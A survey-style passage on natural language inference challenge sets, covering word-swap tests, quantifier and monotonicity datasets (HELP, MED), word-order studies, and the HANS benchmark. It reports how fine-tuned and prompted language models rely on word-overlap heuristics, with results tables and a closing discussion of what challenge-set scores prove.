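The GLUE diagnostic set has too few examples of each phenomenon to measure performance on any of them precisely. In 2018 and 2019, several groups built narrower tests that covered one or two phenomena, with hundreds or thousands of pairs for each. They changed or generated sentences by a fixed rule, and in most cases the correct label followed from the rule. They also controlled every word, so unfamiliar vocabulary could not explain a failure. But rules often produce sentences nobody would write.

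### Swapping two related words

In *Behavior Analysis of NLI Models*, Sanchez Carmona, Mitchell and Riedel (2018) took pairs from SNLI's training data and swapped two related words between the premise and the hypothesis. "A soccer game occurring at sunset" contradicts "A basketball game is occurring at sunrise", and still does after "sunset" and "sunrise" are swapped. Swapping a specific word with a general one can change the label. "A little girl hugs her brother on a footbridge in a forest" entails "A pair of siblings are on a bridge", but after the swap the girl is on a bridge that may not be a footbridge, so the pair is neutral. No rule gives the label in every such case, so the researchers labeled these pairs by hand and discarded incoherent ones.

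They tested ESIM, Decomposable Attention and a conditional encoder, which is a recurrent network that reads the premise and then the hypothesis. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Pairs | ESIM | Decomposable Attention | Conditional encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonyms, original | 97.0 | 94.6 | 82.0 |
| Antonyms, swapped | 93.3 | 94.6 | 73.2 |
| General and specific words, original | 89.8 | 81.9 | 82.8 |
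| General and specific words, swapped | 64.8 | 69.1 | 54.3 |
| The same, where the swap changes the label | 31.5 | 50.9 | 27.1 |

The models had trained on the original pairs, so their high scores on those pairs mean little. The antonym swap is also too easy, because a model can pass it by repeating its earlier answer. Sanchez Carmona and colleagues therefore replaced one of the antonyms so that the label often changed. For example, "An elderly woman sitting on a bench" contradicts "A young mother sits down" but is neutral toward "An aged mother sits down". In one version of this test, ESIM correctly classified only 55% of the pairs whose labels had changed, and in 100 of its 131 errors it gave the same answer as before the change.

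For 40 of the swapped antonym pairs, the training data had no examples with the first word in the premise and the second in the hypothesis. Decomposable Attention got half of these right, compared with 98% of the rest. Glockner and colleagues had found that ESIM learns contradictions largely pair by pair, and these results suggest that models learn each direction of a pair separately. Forty pairs is a small sample, but all three models had the same weakness. They did not have it with unseen pairs of general and specific words, possibly because pre-trained word embeddings contain some information about that relation.

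### Several quantifiers in one sentence

In *Stress-Testing Neural Models of Natural Language Inference with Multiply-Quantified Sentences*, Geiger, Karttunen and colleagues (2018) generated sentences from a small grammar, which controls the whole sentence and not only the words swapped in a caption. Each sentence has a quantifier and noun, a verb, and another quantifier and noun, with optional adjectives, an optional adverb and an optional "does not". The quantifiers are "every", "not every", "some" and "no", and each of the other word classes has 100 words. No content word entails or excludes another, so all the difficulty comes from how the quantifiers, negation and modifiers combine. A program translated each pair into first-order logic, and an automatic theorem prover worked out the label.

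The researchers trained five kinds of network on 500,000 of these pairs and tested them on 10,000 new ones. They were therefore testing what a network can learn from suitable data, whereas most other challenge sets test what it has learned from SNLI or MNLI. The last column below covers neutral pairs whose label would change if the content words matched.

| Network | All pairs (%) | Pairs that depend on content words (%) |
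|---|---|---|
| Averaged word vectors | 69.7 | 82.3 |
| Recurrent | 95.6 | 26.9 |
| Tree-structured | 96.0 | 31.1 |
| Recurrent with attention | 95.8 | 35.7 |
| Tree-structured, with the two sentences aligned | 99.9 | 98.1 |

One such pair has the premise "Every Swiss baker madly rubs some rock" and the hypothesis "Every wild baker sells some rock". The sentences are unrelated, so the label is neutral, but the three networks in the middle of the table predicted "entailment". They had mostly learned the quantifiers, the negation and whether each optional slot was filled, but not which words filled the slots. By those features, the hypothesis differs from the premise only in lacking an adverb. Deleting an adverb there normally preserves truth, since bakers who madly rub rocks also rub rocks.

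This failure is hard to see in an overall score of 96% because it affects few pairs. The recurrent network mislabeled 4.4% of all pairs and 73.1% of the pairs in the last column, so those pairs make up at most about 6% of the test (4.4 divided by 73.1).

Geiger and colleagues blamed the architecture. The plain recurrent and tree-structured networks compress each sentence into 100 numbers before comparing the sentences, and doubling that to 200 made almost no difference. The aligned network compares matching words first and then combines the results, so it never has to store the words themselves. However, *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) reports that a fine-tuned BERT, a general-purpose network, did well on the hardest version of a follow-up dataset. Previously, only tree-structured networks designed for the task had exceeded 50% on that version. BERT's training did include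 labels for every pair of matching phrases, which is more help than a model usually gets.

### HELP and MED

Geiger and colleagues deliberately excluded relations between content words. Monotonicity determines whether a phrase can be replaced by a more general or a more specific one, and reasoning about it requires a model to combine such relations with quantifiers and negation. The GLUE diagnostic set has only 30 examples tagged as downward monotone. Yanaka, Mineshima and colleagues (2019) built *HELP*, a training set of about 36,000 pairs, to test whether models fail on this type of inference merely because they were trained on so few examples of it.

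Their program starts from sentences whose grammar and word senses other researchers had already annotated. It then takes four steps:

1. Find a word such as "every", "no" or "if" that affects monotonicity.
2. Use the grammatical analysis to work out whether each phrase in its scope is in an upward or a downward position.
3. Replace a word with a more general or more specific one from WordNet, or delete a modifier, in the direction that gives an entailment.
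4. Swap premise and hypothesis to get a neutral pair.

"If there's no water, there's no whisky" entails "If there's no facility, there's no whisky". Both "if" and "no" reverse the direction of inference, so the two cancel out and a more general word can replace "water". The inference is valid if water counts as a facility, but the resulting sentence is bizarre. The researchers judged 146 of 500 randomly sampled pairs unnatural, but kept such pairs because they wanted the set for training.

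The same group wanted more natural sentences for testing, so Yanaka, Mineshima and colleagues (2019) presented the Monotonicity Entailment Dataset (MED) in *Can neural networks understand monotonicity reasoning?* Crowdworkers saw a sentence with one phrase underlined and rewrote only that phrase to make it more specific. The monotonicity rule then determined the label, which was entailment if the phrase was in a downward position and non-entailment if it was in an upward one. Three other workers labeled each pair independently.

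All three workers agreed with the rule on only 3,354 of the 15,339 pairs, and none did on 3,650. Workers could also mark a pair as unnatural, so not every disagreement means that they rejected the logic. But some valid inferences do sound wrong. For example, "I saw a dog" entails "I saw a dog or a small cat with green eyes", but hardly anyone would draw that conclusion. Yanaka and colleagues kept the unanimous pairs, reversed some of them to balance the labels, and added 1,314 pairs from linguistics publications and older test sets, for a total of 5,382.

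BERT, fine-tuned on MNLI, scored 82.7% on the upward pairs and 22.8% on the downward ones. Guessing between the two labels would score 50%, so BERT was mostly applying the upward rule to downward pairs. KIM scored only 30.3% on the downward pairs, even though it had access to WordNet. BERT seemed to ignore the words that set the direction of inference. The researchers took downward pairs with "few" that every model had got wrong, and either deleted "few" or changed it to "a few", which reverses the direction. BERT's answers stayed the same. BERT may have learned little about downward inference from MNLI, since the researchers found only 77 downward inferences in its training data.

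Adding HELP to the training data raised BERT's score on downward pairs to 70.3% and lowered its score on upward pairs to 76.0%. Accuracy on MNLI hardly changed. In 240 upward pairs, two downward contexts cancel out. For example, "None of the sopranos sang with fewer than three of the tenors" entails the same sentence with "tenors" replaced by "male singers". BERT's accuracy on these pairs fell from 74.2% to 28.7%, which suggests that it still hadn't learned how the contexts combine. It had probably been getting them right by treating every context as upward, and after training on HELP it reversed the direction once instead of twice.

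Training on HELP also didn't correct a simpler error. The researchers collected 68 problems from FraCaS and the GLUE diagnostic set that every model got wrong, with or without that training. In 44 of them, the correct label was neutral and the hypothesis used only words from the premise, as when "He is either in London or in Paris" is followed by "He is in London".

### The same words in a different order

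Two earlier studies had produced errors of this kind by rearranging words. In *Evaluating Compositionality in Sentence Embeddings* (Dasgupta, Guo and colleagues, 2018), every pair compares two people or things, and the entailed and contradicted hypotheses contain exactly the same words. A model that ignores word order must give both the same answer, so it can get at most half of the pairs right. There are 14,670 pairs of each of three types. The premise in these examples is "The woman is more cheerful than the man":

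| Type | Entailed | Contradicted | InferSent accuracy (%) | Usual answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same words | The woman is more cheerful than the man | The man is more cheerful than the woman | 50.4 | Entailment |
| More/less | The man is less cheerful than the woman | The woman is less cheerful than the man | 50.4 | Contradiction |
| Not | The man is not more cheerful than the woman | The woman is not more cheerful than the man | 45.2 | Contradiction |

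InferSent, trained on SNLI, did no better than a model that ignores word order could. A baseline that averages word vectors scored 30% on the more/less pairs because it often answered "neutral", which is never correct for them. InferSent beat this baseline by 20 points on these pairs while making almost no use of order, although researchers often treated beating such a baseline as proof that a model uses word order.

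*Analyzing machine-learned representations* (Dasgupta, Guo and colleagues, 2019), a longer version of the study, compares InferSent's predictions with statistics from SNLI. In SNLI, 61% of examples whose premise and hypothesis contain a pair of antonyms are contradictions, as are 58% of those with a negation. Of the 1,000 pairs with the greatest word overlap, only 8.5% are contradictions, while 41% are neutral and 51% are entailments. These figures do more to explain why InferSent rarely predicted "contradiction" for such pairs than why it predicted "entailment".

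When Dasgupta and colleagues retrained InferSent on SNLI mixed with 40,000 comparisons, it got over 99% of new comparisons right, and its accuracy on SNLI did not fall. The network could use word order in these sentences, but training on SNLI alone had not required it to do so.

Nie, Wang and Bansal (2018), in *Analyzing Compositionality-Sensitivity of NLI Models*, tested seven models on rearranged SNLI captions. In 971 pairs, the hypothesis swaps the subject and object of the premise, so that, for example, "A woman feeds a horse" becomes "A horse feeds a woman". In another 1,783, an adjective moves from one noun to another. In a sample of each kind, people labeled 84% of the subject–object swaps as contradictions and 88% of the adjective moves as neutral. The models labeled 85% to almost 100% of the subject–object swaps as entailment, and six of the seven did the same for more than 80% of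 the adjective moves.

Training on one kind of change didn't help with the other. After training on subject–object swaps, ESIM got 99% of new swaps right but only 6.5% of the moved-adjective pairs. It wrongly labelled 27% of those pairs as contradictions, up from 10%. Nie and colleagues concluded that no list of such rules could test a model's general grasp of sentence structure, because a language has too many ways to change meaning through structure.

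They therefore looked for ordinary examples that require it. They trained a simple classifier on the words in each sentence and the word pairs across the two, and selected the test examples for which it gave a wrong label a probability of at least 0.7. This filter excludes some examples that look difficult. "We can't not go to sleep" and "We have to go to sleep" seem to test double negation, but the classifier labeled the pair correctly from the words alone.

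The filter selected 999 SNLI examples. ESIM's accuracy was 55% on these, compared with 88% on the full development set. A version of ESIM trained on sentences with their words shuffled scored only 1.4 points lower than the normal version on the full set but 10 points lower on the selected examples, so word order matters more there. The selection also seems to pick up doubtful labels, since human accuracy fell from 88% to 81%. A version of ESIM that follows a parse tree scored 2.2 points higher than the normal version. Nie and colleagues took this as evidence for tree structure, but the difference is only 22 examples.

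### From word order to overlap

In both the comparisons and the subject–object swaps, the models accepted a hypothesis made of the premise's own words. A general rule of accepting such hypotheses would explain both results, but each could also have a narrower explanation. Perhaps the models had never learned what "more than" means, or which noun is the subject.

*Non-entailed subsequences as a challenge for natural language inference* (McCoy and Linzen, 2018) found that models make the same mistake when the words stay in order. "Alice believes Mary is lying" does not entail "Alice believes Mary", although the hypothesis is the first three words of the premise. To keep the vocabulary familiar, McCoy and Linzen assembled such pairs from pieces of MNLI, such as the premise "The Knights believed the story was awful" and the hypothesis "The Knights believed the story". They generated 200 pairs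 and kept the 88 for which at least two of three crowdworkers agreed that the example made sense and was not an entailment.

Five recurrent models scored between 3% and 24%, below the 50% that guessing would give. Most of their correct answers were on premises that happened to contain a negation. When the researchers removed the negation words, no model scored above 3%.

These pairs rule out insensitivity to word order as the whole explanation, because a model that tracked order perfectly could still treat any unbroken piece of a true sentence as true. McCoy and colleagues therefore proposed a more general shortcut, that a premise entails any hypothesis built entirely from its words, with McCoy and Linzen's as a special case. They credited the comparisons as a proof of concept and later reused them to test retrained models, but noted that many of the sentences are implausible. In one, an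 arrogant cat is no nastier than a dog that wears glasses and a white dress. To test the general shortcut, they needed plausible sentences and many different constructions, so that a failure could not be attributed to comparatives or any other single construction.

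## HANS: sentence pairs that share words but not meaning

McCoy and colleagues built HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems) to test that general shortcut. It contains 30,000 sentence pairs. In every pair, the hypothesis uses only words from the premise, but it follows from the premise in exactly half of them. A model that only checks for shared words will answer "entailment" every time and get the other half wrong.

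### The three heuristics

McCoy and colleagues distinguish three versions of the shortcut, which they call heuristics, by how much of the premise's structure the hypothesis has to keep.

| Heuristic | A premise is assumed to entail | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | any hypothesis made of its words | "The lawyer was advised by the actor" → "The actor advised the lawyer" | "The doctors visited the lawyer" → "The lawyer visited the doctors" |
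| Subsequence | any unbroken run of its words | "The artist and the student called the judge" → "The student called the judge" | "The senator near the lawyer danced" → "The lawyer danced" |
| Constituent | any complete unit of its grammar | "Before the actor slept, the senator ran" → "The actor slept" | "If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist" → "The actor slept" |

A constituent is a complete branch of the parse tree, such as a noun phrase or a clause. Its words are adjacent, so every constituent is also an unbroken run of words. The constituent heuristic is therefore a special case of the subsequence heuristic, which is a special case of the lexical overlap heuristic because every unbroken run is made of the premise's words.

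The reverse doesn't hold. "The lawyer danced" is an unbroken run in the sentence about the senator, but it isn't a constituent, because "the lawyer" belongs with "near" and the subject of "danced" is "the senator near the lawyer". "The lawyer visited the doctors" isn't an unbroken run, because its words appear in a different order in the premise. McCoy and colleagues kept the three groups of examples apart, so no example for one heuristic also falls under a narrower one.

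### Why MNLI makes the heuristics attractive

The heuristics give the right answer for most of the MNLI training pairs they apply to. In the table, the overlap counts include the subsequence counts, which include the constituent counts.

| Heuristic | Supporting pairs | Contradicting pairs | Supporting share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 2,158 | 261 | 89 |
| Subsequence | 1,274 | 72 | 95 |
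| Constituent | 1,004 | 58 | 95 |

Of the 261 contradicting pairs, 133 are weak evidence against the overlap heuristic because the premise contains a negation and the hypothesis doesn't, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model can get these right by learning another surface rule, that a negation found only in the premise means contradiction, and still use the overlap heuristic for everything else. McCoy and Linzen had already found signs of such a rule in a pilot study.

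That leaves 128 pairs that neither rule explains, compared with 2,158 that support the heuristic. One has the premise "A subcategory of accuracy is consistency" and the hypothesis "Accuracy is a subcategory of consistency". Another has a premise about Enron executives who "were free to exercise their stock options" and a hypothesis that ends at "free to exercise". The 128 pairs make up 0.03% of the training data, so a model could get all of them wrong while barely lowering its training accuracy.

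The supporting pairs are also rare, at just over half a percent of the training data. Models may have learned the heuristic partly from the many pairs with heavy but incomplete word overlap, which these counts exclude.

McCoy and colleagues also expected a model's design to affect which heuristic it uses. The overlap heuristic suits Decomposable Attention, which ignores word order. ESIM, which processes sentences word by word, might use the subsequence heuristic, and SPINN, which follows a parse tree, might use the constituent heuristic. The researchers tested these three models and the smaller version of BERT, all trained on MNLI.

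### From template to example

Each heuristic has ten templates, five for pairs in which the hypothesis follows and five for pairs in which it doesn't. One of the subsequence templates is:

The N₁ P the N₂ V → The N₂ V

N stands for a noun, P for a preposition and V for a verb. A program turns the template into an example as follows:

1. It fills the slots, for instance with "managers", "near", "scientist" and "resigned". The premise is "The managers near the scientist resigned".
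2. It copies the second noun and the verb into the hypothesis, "The scientist resigned".
3. It assigns the label that belongs to the template. Here that is "non-entailment", because the managers resigned and the scientist may not have.

With 1,000 examples from each of the 30 templates, HANS has 10,000 pairs per heuristic and 15,000 per label.

HANS mostly uses nouns for people, such as doctors, senators and tourists, and verbs for actions that any of them could plausibly perform or undergo. Where a template needed other words, McCoy and colleagues chose them by hand. This helps rule out the possibility that a model rejects a hypothesis only because it is implausible. If the premise were "The student read the book", for example, a model could reject "The book read the student" just because books don't read. A model could reject the rearranged captions that Nie and colleagues used, such as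 "A horse feeds a woman", for the same kind of reason.

"The doctor believed the lawyer saw the officer" doesn't entail "The doctor believed the lawyer", but to recognize this, a model must have learned that a clause can follow "believed". Every verb in HANS therefore appears at least 50 times in MNLI's training data in each construction that its templates require.

HANS merges contradiction and neutral into the single label "non-entailment" because some pairs could reasonably get either label. For example, "The judge helped the actor" doesn't rule out "The actor helped the judge", so the pair is neutral. But a reader would normally take the first sentence to mean that the help went one way, and MNLI's annotators might have called the pair a contradiction. McCoy and colleagues therefore counted either answer as "non-entailment". Merging the labels before training instead gave similar results.

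### Results by heuristic and label

The table gives accuracy in percent. On HANS, guessing would score 50% in every column.

| Model | MNLI | Entailed: overlap | Entailed: subsequence | Entailed: constituent | Non-entailed: overlap | Non-entailed: subsequence | Non-entailed: constituent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable Attention | 72 | 99 | 100 | 97 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| ESIM | 77 | 98 | 100 | 99 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
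| SPINN | 67 | 96 | 96 | 93 | 2 | 6 | 11 |
| BERT | 84 | 95 | 99 | 98 | 16 | 4 | 16 |

BERT averaged 97% on the entailed pairs and 12% on the others, for a total of about 55%. It answered "entailment" for roughly 93% of all the pairs, whereas a model that guessed would have a similar total but get about half of each label right. The other three models totaled between 50% and 51%, and their failures were even more one-sided. A single accuracy figure for HANS is therefore not very informative without the scores for each label.

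Later BERT runs show the same pattern. Min, Yang and Wein (2025), in *When Does Meaning Backfire?*, found an average overall accuracy of 52% across ten runs, with BERT predicting "entailment" for 94.7% of the pairs. *UNMASK* (2026), which compares methods for removing shortcuts from classifiers, reports an overall accuracy of 52.4% for ordinary fine-tuning over three runs. In those runs, accuracy on the non-entailed pairs was 9.5% for overlap, 1.4% for subsequences and 5.3% for constituents, although individual runs varied widely on the overlap pairs.

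### Where BERT noticed a difference

BERT's few correct rejections came mostly from certain templates. It rejected 39% of the false hypotheses built from a conjunction, such as "The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists" followed by "The presidents saw the tourists". It rejected none of the subject–object swaps, such as "The senators mentioned the artist" followed by "The artist mentioned the senators".

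To judge whether BERT understood a construction, we also need to know how often it rejected true hypotheses built from that construction. For many constructions, HANS has both an entailment template and a non-entailment template, so we can compare BERT's answers on the two. This table gives the percentage of pairs BERT labeled "entailment", calculated from McCoy and colleagues' results.

| Pair in which the hypothesis follows | "Entailment" (%) | Pair in which it doesn't | "Entailment" (%) |
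|---|---|---|---|
| "The secretaries saw the scientists and the actors" → "The secretaries saw the actors" | 77 | "The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists" → "The presidents saw the tourists" | 61 |
| "The authors were supported by the tourists" → "The tourists supported the authors" | 100 | "The senators were helped by the managers" → "The senators helped the managers" | 100 |
| "Because the banker ran, the doctors saw the professors" → "The banker ran" | 100 | "Unless the senators ran, the professors recommended the doctor" → "The senators ran" | 50 |
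| "Although the secretaries slept, the judges danced" → "The judges danced" | 100 | "Unless the authors saw the students, the doctors resigned" → "The doctors resigned" | 100 |
| "The president remembered that the actors performed" → "The actors performed" | 99 | "The tourists said that the lawyer saw the banker" → "The lawyer saw the banker" | 78 |
| "The lawyer danced, and the judge supported the doctors" → "The lawyer danced" | 100 | "The judges resigned, or the athletes saw the author" → "The athletes saw the author" | 99 |
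| "Certainly the lawyers advised the manager" → "The lawyers advised the manager" | 100 | "Probably the artists saw the authors" → "The artists saw the authors" | 92 |

BERT's 39% on conjunctions is less impressive because it also rejected 23% of the true hypotheses. Much of its apparent success may come from a general tendency to reject hypotheses of this kind, whether or not they are true.

The clauses after "because" and "unless" are better evidence. BERT accepted every true hypothesis taken from these clauses and rejected half of the false ones, so it had learned something about those words. It hadn't learned that the main clause of an "unless" sentence is conditional too, since it always accepted "The doctors resigned". This may not be clear from ordinary English, because the main clause of a conditional sometimes does follow, as in the GLUE diagnostic pair that begins "If you think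 about it".

BERT failed most clearly on the passive pairs. Both hypotheses use the same words, one with the correct roles and one with the roles reversed, and BERT accepted both every time. Yet McCoy and colleagues cite Yoav Goldberg's earlier finding that BERT does well at matching verbs to their subjects, which requires telling subjects from objects. They conclude that BERT probably represents the difference, but didn't learn from MNLI how it affects inference.

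### SPINN and ESIM

SPINN scored 6% on the non-entailed subsequence pairs and 11% on the constituent pairs, while ESIM scored 2% and 1%. Both models had the same training data, but SPINN also receives a parse tree with each sentence, so "the lawyer danced" in the sentence about the senator never forms a unit in its input. McCoy and colleagues infer that MNLI contains some signal against the heuristics, which a model with the right structure can use.

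The evidence for this is weak. SPINN also wrongly rejected 4% of the entailed subsequence pairs and 7% of the entailed constituent pairs, so its rejections were only slightly more common where they were correct. It was the weakest of the four models on MNLI, and a weaker model may choose a label other than "entailment" more often without good reason. The strongest evidence is the difference between "or" and "and". SPINN rejected 20% of the false hypotheses after "or" and 11% of the true ones after "and", while ESIM rejected 3% and 0%.

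The order of the three heuristics also does not predict which pairs are hardest. BERT did worse on subsequences than on constituents, although every constituent is a subsequence. The subsequence templates may be harder, or a model could adopt the more general rule and learn exceptions to it, such as for clauses that begin with "unless".

### Is HANS too hard for people?

Some of the sentences are hard to read. In "The senators paid in the office danced", a reader is likely to take "paid" as the main verb and then has to reread the sentence after reaching "danced". "Before the actors presented the professors advised the manager" has no comma after "presented", where most writers would put one. If people also fail on such pairs, a model's failure would be less surprising.

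McCoy and colleagues collected judgments on HANS from crowdworkers and from three linguists who didn't know the project. The crowdworkers averaged 76% accuracy, compared with 92% for crowdworkers on MNLI in another study, so HANS is harder than MNLI for people in a hurry. The linguists, who are trained to analyze sentences, averaged 97%.

The 76% already excludes the least careful workers. Each worker judged 57 HANS pairs and ten very easy control pairs, such as a sentence followed by itself. The researchers dropped the 105 of 200 workers who got a control pair wrong. The remaining workers spent 8.9 seconds on each example, about twice as long as those who were dropped.

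Crowdworkers labeled 75% of the entailed pairs and 77% of the non-entailed pairs correctly, while BERT got 97% and 12% right. If the crowdworkers had relied on shared words, they would have made most of their mistakes on the non-entailed pairs. Difficulty could explain a low score for BERT, but not why nearly all of its errors were on the non-entailed pairs.

Shared words could still mislead people on individual templates despite an even split overall. For example, psychologists have found that after reading "As Jerry played the violin gathered dust in the attic", some people say that Jerry played the violin. That sentence has the same structure as one of the HANS subsequence templates.

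A few labels are debatable as well. HANS labels "The actor slept" as following from "Before the actor slept, the senator ran", but "before" doesn't always guarantee that the later event took place. For example, it is true that Mozart died before he finished his Requiem, though he never finished it. These cases are all in the entailed half of the set, where the models scored close to 100%, so they can't explain the failures on the other half.

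### Does the failure prove that a model uses the heuristics?

A model that used the heuristics would score near zero on the non-entailed pairs, but a model might also score that low for other reasons. McCoy and colleagues say only that the models' behavior was "consistent with the use of the heuristics".

The models may instead predict "entailment" for short, unusual sentences about senators and bankers, regardless of how many words the two sentences share. HANS alone can't rule this out because it has no low-overlap pairs for comparison. The models' MNLI scores show that they don't favor "entailment" on all input, but they could still favor it on sentences like these.

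Results on other sets make this explanation less likely. Models made the same mistake on Nie and colleagues' rearranged captions and on many of Dasgupta and colleagues' comparisons. Those sets differ from HANS in vocabulary and sentence structure, but their hypotheses also repeat the words of the premise.

It is harder to tell which rule a model follows. Decomposable Attention and ESIM failed almost completely on all three groups, as they would if they used only the broadest heuristic. But they might instead use a looser rule, such as treating "entailment" as more likely when the sentences share more words. Every HANS pair has complete overlap, so both rules predict the same answers.

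Researchers can learn more by examining a model's internals. *The Heuristic Core* (2024) compared many subnetworks, which are parts of a trained model that can perform the task on their own. Some of these subnetworks didn't generalize to new kinds of examples at all. Nine attention heads appeared in every subnetwork for MNLI. Most of these had simple attention patterns, which suggests that they compute shallow features of the input. In a similar study of a question-matching task, many of the corresponding heads linked words that occur in both sentences.

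This supports the idea that shallow matching is part of how these models work, but it doesn't mean that a model contains a separate shortcut one could remove. When the researchers disabled the nine heads one at a time, removing some of them made the full model generalize worse. The parts of the model that handle harder cases seem to build on the same simple features.

### Prompted language models

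The four models McCoy and colleagues tested had learned the task from MNLI. A large language model can instead attempt HANS without further training, using a prompt, which is a written instruction that may include a few solved examples. If the heuristics came only from training on MNLI, prompted models should mostly avoid them.

*Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) reports 70.2% accuracy on HANS for a model with 530 billion parameters, given two solved examples in its prompt. GPT-2, with 1.5 billion, never did significantly better than chance. The larger model's accuracy rose to 73% when both examples were entailments. Examples of one label made the model choose that label more often, so it had apparently been answering "non-entailment" too often, the opposite of BERT's error. With more examples and a correction for its preference between the two answers,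 it reached 78.6%.

Two later studies report separate scores for each label and heuristic. Mueller, Webson and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly*, put eight MNLI pairs with their answers in the prompt and asked whether the hypothesis was "definitely true". They used 600 HANS pairs, 100 for each combination of heuristic and label. Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, asked for one of the three usual labels, and their results below come from prompts without examples. The entailed column averages the three heuristics, and all figures are percentages.

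| Model | Study | Entailed | Non-entailed: overlap | Non-entailed: subsequence | Non-entailed: constituent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, fine-tuned | McCoy and colleagues | 97 | 16 | 4 | 16 |
| GPT-4 | Mueller and colleagues | 97 | 94 | 48 | 49 |
| GPT-3.5 (code-davinci-002) | Mueller and colleagues | 92 | 99 | 70 | 74 |
| PaLM | Mueller and colleagues | 98 | 97 | 57 | 27 |
| Flan-PaLM | Mueller and colleagues | 100 | 78 | 36 | 3 |
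| Llama 2, 70B | Mueller and colleagues | 94 | 99 | 78 | 27 |
| GPT-4 | Yuan and colleagues | 96 | 100 | 74 | 80 |
| Gemini-Pro | Yuan and colleagues | 83 | 98 | 49 | 47 |
| Llama 2 Chat, 13B | Yuan and colleagues | 98 | 42 | 6 | 1 |
| Mistral, 7B | Yuan and colleagues | 54 | 96 | 74 | 76 |

The stronger models had largely stopped accepting a hypothesis just because it rearranges the premise's words, but they still often accepted one that copies an unbroken piece of the premise. Flan-PaLM, a version of PaLM with extra training on instructions, rejected only 3% of the false constituent pairs.

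The prompt can affect accuracy as much as the choice of model. GPT-4 rejected 49% of the false constituent pairs in one study and 80% in the other. The solved examples don't seem to explain the gap, because GPT-4 got 92% of these pairs right when Yuan and colleagues added three MNLI examples. The gap might come from the wording of the question, the option to answer "neutral" or a different version of GPT-4.

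A model can also score well on the non-entailed pairs by rejecting too many hypotheses in general. In the same study, Mistral did about as well as GPT-4 on these pairs but accepted only 54% of the entailed hypotheses, whereas GPT-4 mostly distinguished the two kinds of pair.

A score of zero can be just as ambiguous. With three examples in the prompt, the 6-billion-parameter ChatGLM3 answered "entailment" to every HANS pair. It also scored only 35.6% on a sample of MNLI with equal numbers of each label, where always answering "entailment" would score 33.3%. ChatGLM3 evidently favored "entailment" whatever the pair, so its failure on HANS is not evidence that shared words misled it. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat scored 58% on the same MNLI sample but rejected fewer than 4% of the false HANS hypotheses, so its preference for "entailment" does seem to depend on the kind of pair.

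### Reasoning steps and model size

The two studies reach different conclusions about chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Mueller and colleagues had models describe the grammar of both sentences first. This lowered GPT-4's accuracy on non-entailed pairs from 64% to 58% and Llama 2's from 68% to 51%, though it raised CodeLlama's from 69% to 79%. Yuan and colleagues asked for step-by-step analysis and concluded that this reduces models' reliance on shortcuts.

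Some of that reduction is only a change in which answer a model prefers. Step-by-step analysis raised the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat from 16% to 58% on the non-entailed pairs but lowered it from 98% to 55% on the entailed ones, so its overall accuracy stayed at about 57%. GPT-4 rose from 80% to 94% on the false constituent pairs but fell from 74% to 61% on the false subsequences.

A model's written reasoning can also contain the mistake it is supposed to prevent. One pair had the premise "The manager near the professor recommended the bankers" and the hypothesis "The professor recommended the bankers". Gemini-Pro wrote that the two statements were "syntactically identical" and concluded that the hypothesis followed.

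Yuan and colleagues also conclude that larger models are more prone to shortcuts when they answer without reasoning steps, but their figures for Llama 2 Chat don't show a steady trend. Without examples, the average score on non-entailed pairs was 37% for the smallest version, 16% for the middle one and 43% for the largest.

In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) tested a newer family, Llama 3.1, at 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters and found the opposite pattern, with larger models doing better on HANS. All of them did poorly without solved examples and much better with even one. The researchers also searched the training data of two models they had built themselves and found little or no text from HANS, so memorization is unlikely to have raised those models' scores.

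### Results from 2025 and 2026

Min and colleagues tested GPT-4o on all of HANS in 2025. It scored 82%, with or without five solved examples. On MNLI, it scored 91% when it only had to say whether the hypothesis followed. Much stronger models have appeared since, so the 82% does not indicate how the leading models of late 2026 would score.

Min and colleagues then added a diagram of each sentence's meaning to the prompt, showing who did what to whom. GPT-4o's score rose to 87% on HANS but fell to 75% on MNLI. The diagrams exaggerated small differences between sentences, which made GPT-4o answer "No" more often on both sets. Most of the additional "No" answers happened to be right on HANS and wrong on MNLI.

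Small models still do little better than chance on HANS when prompted. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) reports 52.3% for the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3. The researchers identified attention heads that help the model connect a word like "who" to its role later in the sentence, as in "the athlete who the judges admired". Strengthening those heads by half raised the score to 54.9%. Without separate figures for the two labels, we can't tell whether the gain reflects better use of grammar or a small shift toward one answer.

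## What a low or a high score on a challenge set proves

A model may score badly on a challenge set because its training data lacked the kind of example the set contains, because models of its design can't learn the phenomenon being tested, or because the set has faults, such as wrong labels. More varied training data can fix the first problem but not the second. If the low score comes from wrong labels, neither the training data nor the model needs changing.

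Disputable labels are common. Madaan and colleagues read 40 MNLI pairs that the largest Llama 3.1 model had apparently got wrong, and found every one open to interpretation. In one pair, the premise is "I thought working on Liddy's campaign would be better than working on Bob's", and the hypothesis is "I thought I would like working on Liddy's campaign the best". MNLI labels the pair neutral, but the model answered "entailment", as did 66 of the 100 people who labeled it for another study. Disputable labels limit how much a very high score can mean, but they rarely explain a very low one. Annotators accepted 86% of the labels in the antonym stress test, yet five of the first six models tested on it scored below 20%.

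A low score can come from a gap in the training data or a limit of the model, and it is hard to tell which. Geiger, Karttunen and colleagues (2019) argue in *Posing Fair Generalization Tasks for Natural Language Inference* that we can't blame a model for a failure unless we are certain its training data were sufficient. They call training data fair if a simple learner could solve the whole task by memorizing what each operation does to each possible input. Suppose the task is to evaluate sentences of the form "if A then B", where A and B are each true or false and B may have a "not" in front of it. There are eight such sentences, but four are enough if they show "not" applied to both truth values and "if" applied to all four combinations of truth values, and the data also give the truth value of each part.

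Standard recurrent and tree-structured networks failed even on inference data that Geiger and colleagues had proved fair, meaning that the training data contained enough evidence to pass the test. Missing data therefore can't explain those failures. BERT later did well on the hardest version. The proof only works for artificial languages, because nobody can list every operation that English inference requires, so we can't use it to decide whether MNLI contains enough evidence for a model to pass HANS.

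### Inoculation by fine-tuning

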